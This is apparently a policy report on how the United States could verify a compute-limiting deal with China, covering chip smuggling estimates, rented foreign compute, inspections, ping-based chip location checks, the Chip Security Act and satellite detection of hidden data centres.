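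How much this counts against tracing depends partly on how much effort went into it. Malaysia began to require permits for shipping American AI chips only in 2025, under American pressure. The Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the case became public. The United States did not add licence requirements for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil until November 2026, when it cited the risk of diversion. With licences, permits and routine checks on whether buyers had room for what they bought, the largest cases would probably have been discovered sooner. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the three governments now cooperate. Still, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says that chips are slipping through even after the United States stepped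 up enforcement.

Outside researchers deserve credit for estimating the loss at all without subpoenas or spies. Their upper bound of 1.6 million H100e rules out a secret Chinese stock on the American scale. But they didn't produce the estimate until 2026, for chips that had moved in 2024 and 2025, and its range is still wide. The gap between the low and high ends is 1.3 million H100e, more than the total attributed to China in Epoch AI's ownership data.

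There is also reason to expect the next bound to be worse. Much of the evidence exists because the people at the Chinese end hid very little. Selling these chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers advertised them and talked to reporters. Universities left purchase records that C4ADS could find, and Chinese customs officers included the servers in their statistics. If China's government decided to break a deal, it would have strong reason to keep such records from outsiders. American investigators would then have to rely on evidence from outside China, which is of little use for chips made there.

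Even a good bound on how many chips entered China doesn't show where they are. An inspector who accepted the median estimate would still have to find 660,000 H100e.

### Chips a rival rents abroad

Chinese companies also use chips that they do not own, in data centres outside China. Most of this was legal until recently. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese internet company Tencent got access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

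Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many chips Chinese companies rent in this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is all the capacity the big American cloud companies have left after serving American AI developers, and actual use is probably far below it. But even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. How a deal treats rented chips could therefore change China's total more than finding every smuggled chip would.

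Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad arguably belong in China's total, because a model trained on rented chips is as useful as one trained on chips the developer owns. Fortune (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Because the chips stayed in Malaysia, a count of hardware in China would not include them. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, which may cover a chip's whole working life.

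The case against counting chips rented abroad as China's is that China has less control over them. The owner can cut off a Chinese customer, and the host government can order it to, whereas no foreign government can switch off a chip in a Chinese building. The rented chips are also in commercial data centres whose operators know where they are, so a search would not need to find them. China could not open a Japanese company's data centre to American inspectors even if it wanted to. And if the owner's government also declared the chips, they would be counted twice.

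A deal could accept both arguments because they concern different questions. The owner or host country would declare the chips and let inspectors see them, while the work done on them would count towards the tenant's limits. Chips that a Chinese company owns abroad through a subsidiary would count as China's. Host countries would have to take part, and cloud companies would have to find out who their customers really are and report them. ChinaTalk argues that without such customer checks the American government cannot know how China is using computing power.

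A new American rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, goes some way towards this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it to stop companies from getting around the export controls by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

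The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American government's measure of chip speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, would be almost fifty times the threshold.

If data centres comply, the licence applications will give the American government its first list of the larger rentals. The list will have gaps because the duty to apply depends on what the exporter knows about the final customer, and company registers may not show who that is, as with Megaspeed. The threshold also applies separately to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so smaller rentals at separate sites need no licence and the list will not show the total that a Chinese company rents.

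## Checking declared chips by inspection and location signals

Under a deal, the rival would have to help count its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this cooperative verification, in which one state tries to show that it is keeping the agreement and the other examines the evidence. American inspectors could get a list of Chinese data centres and count the chips inside them, which no satellite can do, but the Chinese government would decide which data centres to list.

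### Declarations and a shared registry

A useful declaration would give the address of every site and the model and serial number of each chip there. States have disclosed comparable secrets before. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

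Serial numbers let inspectors compare lists of individual chips as well as totals. Suppose Nvidia recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 chips it sold to a server maker. Each number should later appear in some country's declaration or in a record of scrapped chips. If 100 don't, investigators know which chips to ask about and who bought them first, whereas totals alone would show at most a shortfall of 100. A serial number that turns up at two sites is also a warning, because at least one of the two chips must be mislabelled.

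A shared registry would keep these lists up to date as chips move. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed a step towards one, which would require companies to notify the American government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. This would cover later resales, which investigators now tend to lose track of.

Comparing China's declaration with the maker's records is a weaker check for chips made in China, because the Chinese government can instruct the maker. If Huawei's records and China's declaration both omitted a batch of chips, the comparison would show no unmatched serial numbers from that batch.

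### Inspecting the declared sites

The simplest inspections need no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. They think this could start immediately if the inspectors had access.

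Seals and cameras save inspectors from recounting every chip at each visit. A tamper-evident seal on a rack shows whether anyone has opened it since the last count. Nuclear inspectors rely on similar measures, but a data centre is busier than a store of nuclear material, and its technicians have to open racks to replace failed servers. The operator would need to log each opening and keep the removed chips for inspectors to see. Otherwise the count would gradually stop matching the registry.

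Nuclear inspectors also check that a plant matches its building plans. The same check suits data centres because AI chips need a lot of power. An H100 needs about a kilowatt, so a building with a 10-megawatt supply and 6,000 declared H100s has enough power for about 4,000 more. The owner may be planning to expand, but inspectors would have a reason to look in the other halls and ask for the electricity records.

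A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspect site that the other side has not declared. According to Baker, nuclear inspectors choose such sites using their own analysis and tips from national intelligence agencies. They investigate suspect sites much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes these visits politically easier. Inspectors need to know where an undeclared site is before they can visit it, and finding it is a separate problem.

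Baker looked at three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure by the strongest verification system for each. This is encouraging, but the systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, and nobody can count violations that went unnoticed. An earlier system, designed around declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

Cost may not be the main obstacle to inspections. Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that inspecting AI data centres would directly cost about the same as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less, but there are far more chips to inspect now.

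### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to check every declared chip. If a share *f* of the declared chips is absent and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the probability that they find at least one absence is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is absent, each chip inspectors check has a probability of 1 − *f* of being in place, and the probability that all *n* checked chips are in place is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips are absent and inspectors check 300, that probability is about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one absence.

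The size of the fleet hardly matters. Three hundred checks work about as well for 2 million chips as for 50,000, provided the same share is absent. But 1% of a large fleet is a lot of chips, and detecting a smaller absence takes more checks. For a declared fleet of 2 million chips, the numbers are:

| Share absent | Chips absent | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | About 60 |
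| 1% | 20,000 | About 300 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | About 3,000 |

These numbers hold only if inspectors pick each chip independently. Checking whole racks of 72 chips would save time, but if entire racks are emptied, checking five racks is only about as informative as checking five individual chips. If 1% of the racks were empty, inspectors who checked all 360 places in five racks would have only a 5% chance of finding an empty one. They would also need to choose the sample themselves and announce it late, so that the operator couldn't prepare.

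A single missing chip doesn't prove much. If 0.5% of the chips are away for repair on a normal day, a random check of 300 chips has a 78% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors could tell a repair from an unexplained absence only if the operator had recorded the removal beforehand.

The formula tests only whether declared chips exist. It cannot reveal undeclared chips, however many checks inspectors make. In the earlier invented ledger, inspectors found every declared chip, yet the country could still have been hiding up to 500,000 others. A country that left one secret site out of an otherwise accurate declaration would pass the test just as perfectly as an honest country.

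### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between visits, chips could report their location over the internet. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends working out the location from signal delay. This is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It works as follows:

1. Each chip holds a secret number, its private key. The registry holds a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's digital signature.
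2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.
4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
5. The server converts the travel time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

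Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it spends at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cautious verifier might allow 1,500 km in case the signal travels by radio, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If several servers measure the delay, each measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

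Extra delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is outside a country, but a slow one proves very little. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that answers a server there within 10 milliseconds isn't in mainland China. The same reply to a server in Hanoi wouldn't rule out mainland China, because much of southern China is within 1,000 km of Hanoi.

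Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart, and it may not even show which country a chip is in, since the Malaysian state of Johor is separated from Singapore by a strait about a kilometre wide. The location also doesn't show who is using the chip, which matters if a Chinese company is renting it.

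These limits make signal delay better suited to export controls than to a deal. An export official wants to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia has ended up in China, while an inspector under a deal wants to know which building in China a chip is in. With servers near the declared sites, delay measurements could still show that chips declared in Inner Mongolia had not moved to Guangdong since the last visit. Both governments would have to trust those servers, including the ones on Chinese soil. A chip that stopped answering would give inspectors a lead, although it might just have broken. Delay measurements would miss undeclared chips, because those would not be on the list of chips to contact.

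The method works only if nobody else has the chip's private key, because the server measures the distance to whatever device signs the reply. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue, since someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that adversaries with physical access may be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. Key extraction is a more serious risk in a deal between states than in efforts to stop smuggling, because a government has skilled engineers and can keep chips in its own buildings for years.

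### American plans to track exported chips

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) assesses which of these methods would work for American export controls, based on their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates delay measurements, which it calls ping-based location verification, and physical inspections highest, ahead of video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. CSET prefers a central ping system with a small number of inspections to follow up leads, because pings are more cost-effective and scale better.

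CSET concludes that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Earlier research cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* seems more optimistic, suggesting that rolling out the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. The two estimates may differ mainly in what they include, since a working system also needs servers, up-to-date records and people to investigate when a chip seems to be in the wrong place. CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and would have a certified third party run the servers. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the method's significant shortcomings have had too little attention.

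Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but Congress had yet to pass the bill.

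The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for checking whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The mechanism could be a ping or periodic on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, because an operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

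Supporters and critics also disagree about the act's side effects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports it, says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may reassure buyers, but a deal between governments would need a different arrangement because each would want to see data about the other's chips. In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), the R Street Institute complains that putting the act into the defence bill inhibits debate. The paper's subtitle, "Building an Attack Surface", suggests a worry that tracking features could give hackers a new way in.

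The chip industry has given conflicting answers about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

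Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, and that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

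Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and the tool's coverage is still small. The company had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so the 100,000 chips the tool covers are less than 1.5% of even that total.

### China's objection and the chips that cannot answer

Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer reports that the American tracking bill appears to have fuelled their concerns. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer adds that delay-based tracking doesn't need either.

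This answers the narrower concern, but China could still reasonably object. If American law required the tracking and an American company controlled the firmware, the United States would learn about Chinese data centres without giving China anything in return. Chinese officials would also struggle to know what a later update might do. American officials would have the same doubts about a location report signed by a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into chips.

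China might be more willing to accept tracking under a deal if both sides could examine the code, run the servers jointly and receive the same kind of data about each other. Scher and Thiergart note that remote checks need no physical access and may reveal only a chip's general location. This low precision limits what inspectors can learn, but it could make the checks easier for a secretive government to accept.

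Even if China agreed, most of its current chips couldn't use Nvidia's system as it stands. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed reports behind Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The A800s, H800s and H20s that China bought legally are older designs, as are the H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong.

Chinese-made chips are a larger gap. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about half of the computing power inside China. The Chip Security Act applies to American-controlled chips sent abroad, so it does not cover Huawei chips used in China. A deal could require Huawei to put a private key in each new chip, but American inspectors would have to trust that the manufacturer had kept no copies of the keys.

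Separate devices might cover both older and Chinese-made chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor alongside existing chips to report their location. Baker and colleagues think monitoring devices vetted by both sides could be fitted to existing hardware, but say the technology needs much more research. Until such devices are ready, checking China's existing chips would depend mainly on inspectors counting them on site.

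## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Outside analysts can measure a large data centre fairly well once they know roughly where it is. Finding one that a government is trying to hide is harder, and there is very little public evidence on how often a search would succeed.

### What a large cluster looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a cluster that draws 10 megawatts needs equipment that can remove about 10 megawatts of heat. AI chips also sit unusually close together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. Indoor fans and air conditioners can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors.

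Epoch AI recognises an AI data centre by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Many ordinary buildings have one of these features.

| Trace | What shows it | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Satellite images of substations and generators; utility records of a high, steady load | Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines |
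| Cooling equipment | Sharp satellite images; aerial photographs | Hospitals, hotels, large offices |
| Waste heat | Thermal cameras; vapour above cooling towers | Factories, data centres without AI chips |
| Construction | Repeated satellite images; building permits | Warehouses, factories |
| Specialised purchases | Sales records, company accounts, permits that list equipment | Any other data centre |

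A data centre uses about as much power at night as during the day, whereas most businesses use far less at night. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Substations also vary by country. American ones usually stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out.

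Cooling equipment is the most telling sign, though some large sites show little of it. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a visit by SemiAnalysis researchers to Galaxy, a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts that has no central chillers. Its heat still has to leave the buildings, but an analyst looking for rows of chillers might not recognise the site.

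Thermal cameras detect the heat that data centres give off. The best commercial thermal satellite, HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026, can make out details about 3.5 metres across. In *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, SynMax, which sells thermal monitoring, used it to judge that a 50-megawatt unit with a reported start date of October 2025 was not yet running. SynMax already knew where the building was, so the example doesn't show how well thermal cameras would find an unknown one.

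Construction is easier to see. Free satellite images with a resolution of 10 metres are enough to show newly cleared land. The workforce can also be large. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. A cluster installed in an existing building leaves much less of this evidence.

Building a data centre also requires large purchases. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, including $12 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would spend about $120 million on everything except its computers. Outsiders can learn about some of these purchases from American air-quality permits, which often state how many backup generators a site will have. But even companies that no treaty restricts try to keep their plans quiet. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers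 often use opaque holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

### What open-source analysts have found

Epoch AI's catalogue covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025 and roughly 27% in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By mid-September it covered 44%, across 86 sites (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*), close to the December figure of 46%.

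Most of these discoveries began with a written source that gave Epoch AI an approximate location to search in satellite images. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across one owned by Amazon and another by Microsoft.

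After finding a site, Epoch AI estimates its computing equipment's power from the cooling units:

*IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each unit ÷ cooling overhead*

Epoch AI's analysts estimate a data centre's power use from its cooling equipment, allowing for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI believes 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistakes happen when the analysts misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

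Satellite images can also be used to check a developer's claims about construction. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a US non-profit, presents two case studies. The first follows a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only around August.

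The other case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The analyst compared a new substation with a neighbouring one by size and inferred that it would supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the local utility's announcement. Photographs from an aeroplane also helped to enforce the site's limit on gas turbines. They showed 35 turbines when xAI had permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after local people complained.

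The Federation of American Scientists is less hopeful that data centres can be found without some prior knowledge of where they are, because even very large ones may look too generic to identify. Cost is also a problem for outside researchers. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one complete picture of China would cost at least $144 million. A government with its own satellites could photograph the whole country, but its analysts would still have to work out which buildings were data centres.

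Epoch AI's most detailed study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. In it, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined satellite images of three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings on Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The roofs in the north zone had few or no cooling units, so the buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with dense rows of cooling towers and chillers, enough to cool 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

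Cottier and Bye could also tell that some of the buildings were running. Vapour seemed to hang above a cooling tower at one, and fans elsewhere had left coloured "ghosts" in the image, a sign that they were turning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was operating by June 2025. An analyst watching the area would have had about 20 months' warning before any AI chips were running there.

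The images are much less informative about what is inside. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three working buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They based the mix of chips on estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after sale. At 81,000 H100e, the site has about 480 H100e for each megawatt of computing equipment. Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's chips, has about 1,160 by the figures given earlier. The roofs at Horinger would look the same if the buildings contained chips that efficient, but the same 170 megawatts could then support almost 200,000 H100e.

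None of these sites was hidden. Officials held a ceremony when work began at Horinger, Huawei published documents about the servers, and the local government announced the completion of the fourth building. Khazna issued press releases about Ajman, and the Memphis utility published a satellite image with the Colossus substations marked. These studies are good evidence that analysts can check a developer's claims about a known site, but weak evidence about secret sites.

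Coverage of China is also thin, even though its government and companies publicise many data centres. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If all three are about the same size, together they hold roughly 250,000 H100e, about an eighth of the 2 million or so that China had at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of what it has now.

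### How small a data centre can searchers find?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare clusters of four sizes, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide them:

| Cluster | Power | Outdoor cooling | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Good |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Large chillers or an array of cooling towers | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
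| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much worse |
| 100 H100e | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No distinctive trace |

Deliberate concealment makes data centres of every size harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think a 100,000 H100e cluster would be difficult to hide, but they don't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, a range that includes Horinger. They also use ownership records to estimate that about a million of the world's chips may remain unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. This limit is not much help, because a cluster of a million H100e would be almost as large as Colossus 2, and satellites would probably reveal it long before the records did.

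Searchers can do better if the rival gives them more access. Satellites need no permission. Drones and aircraft take more detailed pictures, and from an angle, but a government can close its airspace to them, and the pictures still show only the outside of a building. Checking utility records as well would shorten the list of suspected sites, because the records contain information that pictures don't. But the rival would have to let its utilities cooperate, and their records would not include a site that generates its own power, although its generators may be visible, as the turbines at Colossus were.

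Even with full utility records, searchers would have many sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount because data on China are incomplete. Smaller clusters would be harder to pick out, since millions of American businesses each use a similar amount of electricity to a 100-kilowatt cluster.

Ground sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from compressors and fans. They have to be close to the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Their main advantage over cameras is that they can detect underground sites. Insiders and intercepted communications also provide leads, and have a longer record of finding secret projects.

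#### Where the 10-megawatt threshold comes from

The threshold of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, is based largely on one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published Data Center Classifier, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

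Koopmanschap and Barten support the threshold with an engineering argument. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller sites use equipment that is common on other buildings. A 10-megawatt AI cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd.

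This makes 10 megawatts a reasonable rule of thumb, though Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The test measured how many data centres the program recognised, but they give no figure for how many other buildings it mistook for data centres, and such mistakes would make a real search harder. If a program wrongly picked out one building in a thousand, in a country with a million buildings worth checking, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate, perhaps for a handful of real sites.

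The number of H100e that a megawatt can support also depends on the chips. At Horinger's efficiency, 10 megawatts supports only about 4,800 H100e, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e built from the same Huawei chips would need about 21 megawatts. A satellite search should therefore be somewhat better at finding data centres that use Chinese chips than those that use smuggled American ones.

A hidden cluster may also be inside a building that everyone knows about. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres in China, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. It reports that published estimates of the country's capacity differ 15-fold, so outsiders disagreed even about the size of the ordinary industry. At Horinger, the amount of rooftop cooling separated the likely AI buildings from their neighbours, which suggests one way to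 narrow the list. But that comparison was between whole buildings, and a few AI racks in a large ordinary data centre would change its cooling much less.

### Tracking chips or looking for data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should rely more on tracking chips than on looking for data centres, because a state could spread its chips over many small sites. Their argument has four main premises:

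1. Many small clusters can do the work of a large one. With distributed training, in which separate sites train one model together, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could replace one with 100,000.
2. Each small cluster is hard to notice. Five thousand H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.
3. Plenty of places already have enough power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and add that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with tens of megawatts of electrical output or more.
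4. Chips are becoming more efficient. Computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so the same amount of computing needs less and less power.

Scher and Thiergart add that chips are closer to what a deal would regulate. In 2024 more than 80% of data-centre power went to non-AI work, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would find no AI chips at most of them, and some of the sites would be politically sensitive. New chips also come from fewer than 20 factories, which are easier to watch than thousands of buildings. They would still monitor data-centre construction, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

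The first premise is the least certain. Scher and Thiergart say that they reviewed the research on distributed training only briefly, and they offer a 30% cost increase as an illustration of what a state could afford, not as a measurement. If that 30% went on extra chips, the 20 sites would become 26. Companies have mostly trained their largest models at single sites, but this is a weak objection because they have had little need to distribute training. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that data centres would grow fast enough for companies to keep training at single sites for at least two years.

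Koopmanschap and Barten's findings support the second premise, because 6 megawatts is below their threshold. The third looks even stronger for China now than when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Twenty 6-megawatt clusters need 120 megawatts, about 0.5% of the Chinese capacity that SemiAnalysis has mapped.

Better chip efficiency would help a hidden project only if the deal's control of new chips failed. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, a 6-megawatt site fitted with new chips could hold about four times as much computing power after three years. Chips that a state hid before signing the deal would not become more efficient.

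One reply to Scher and Thiergart is that AI projects involve too many people and too much equipment to stay secret. This is a good argument against a hidden data centre the size of Colossus 2, but Scher and Thiergart are worried about sites some 150 times smaller. Epoch AI calls the common comparison with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt", because the cooling systems of a gigawatt-scale site are large enough to see in satellite images. It adds that building such a site often takes thousands of workers from several organisations, who are hard to vet. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of similar numbers in China, with nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data-centre projects near Galaxy, or about 1,400 per project.

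Splitting chips among many small sites gives searchers more chances to find one. If they have a 5% chance of finding any given site, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20. If the chance for each site is only 1%, they have an 18% chance. These figures assume that the sites are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. If one purchasing office supplied all of them, finding one site might lead searchers to the rest. But if all 20 were disguised as ordinary buildings in the same way, a method that missed one would probably miss the others.

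Purchases alone seem unlikely to arouse suspicion. At Epoch AI's American prices, 120 megawatts of new buildings, power equipment and cooling would cost about $1.4 billion. That would stand out in a small country but much less in China, where Galaxy alone built a 120-megawatt first phase within a year, at about a fifth of American costs. A state that used existing buildings would need to buy even less. Purchase records would be more useful for following up a lead from another source, such as an employee.

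Scher and Thiergart say that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". This seems right, at least if searchers have only outside evidence, and China might well have the chips at the start of a deal. Tracking chips would solve the problem only for those that trackers can follow from the factory. Trackers have already lost track of the smuggled chips and have no independent records of Huawei's, so a verifier would still have to look for the buildings or find someone who knew where they were.

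## How secret state projects have been discovered

Governments have discovered many secret weapons programmes through people who worked on them, and also by intercepting messages, tracking purchases and noticing which scientists had stopped publishing. But the discovery often came years after the work began. Someone who works in a hidden data centre can likewise give its address, even if the building looks like any other.

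### What insiders, messages and money could reveal

Human intelligence is information from people. A recruited agent stays in their job and reports secretly to a foreign service, a defector leaves and takes their knowledge with them, and a whistleblower reports a violation, ideally through a protected channel. The difference matters for a hidden AI project because an agent can report when chips are moved, while a defector's information starts to go out of date when they leave.

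Quite a few people would know at least part of the secret. Baker and colleagues list the AI researchers, the officials who ordered the project, the people who build, maintain and guard the data centre, the suppliers of chips and energy, and the finance and legal staff. A technician who installs servers could reveal the data centre's location without knowing what the servers compute, while a researcher who works remotely might know the model thoroughly without knowing anything about the building.

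According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, insiders are the leakiest part of any security project, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. Some of them were Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, though both lists probably leave out most data-centre staff.

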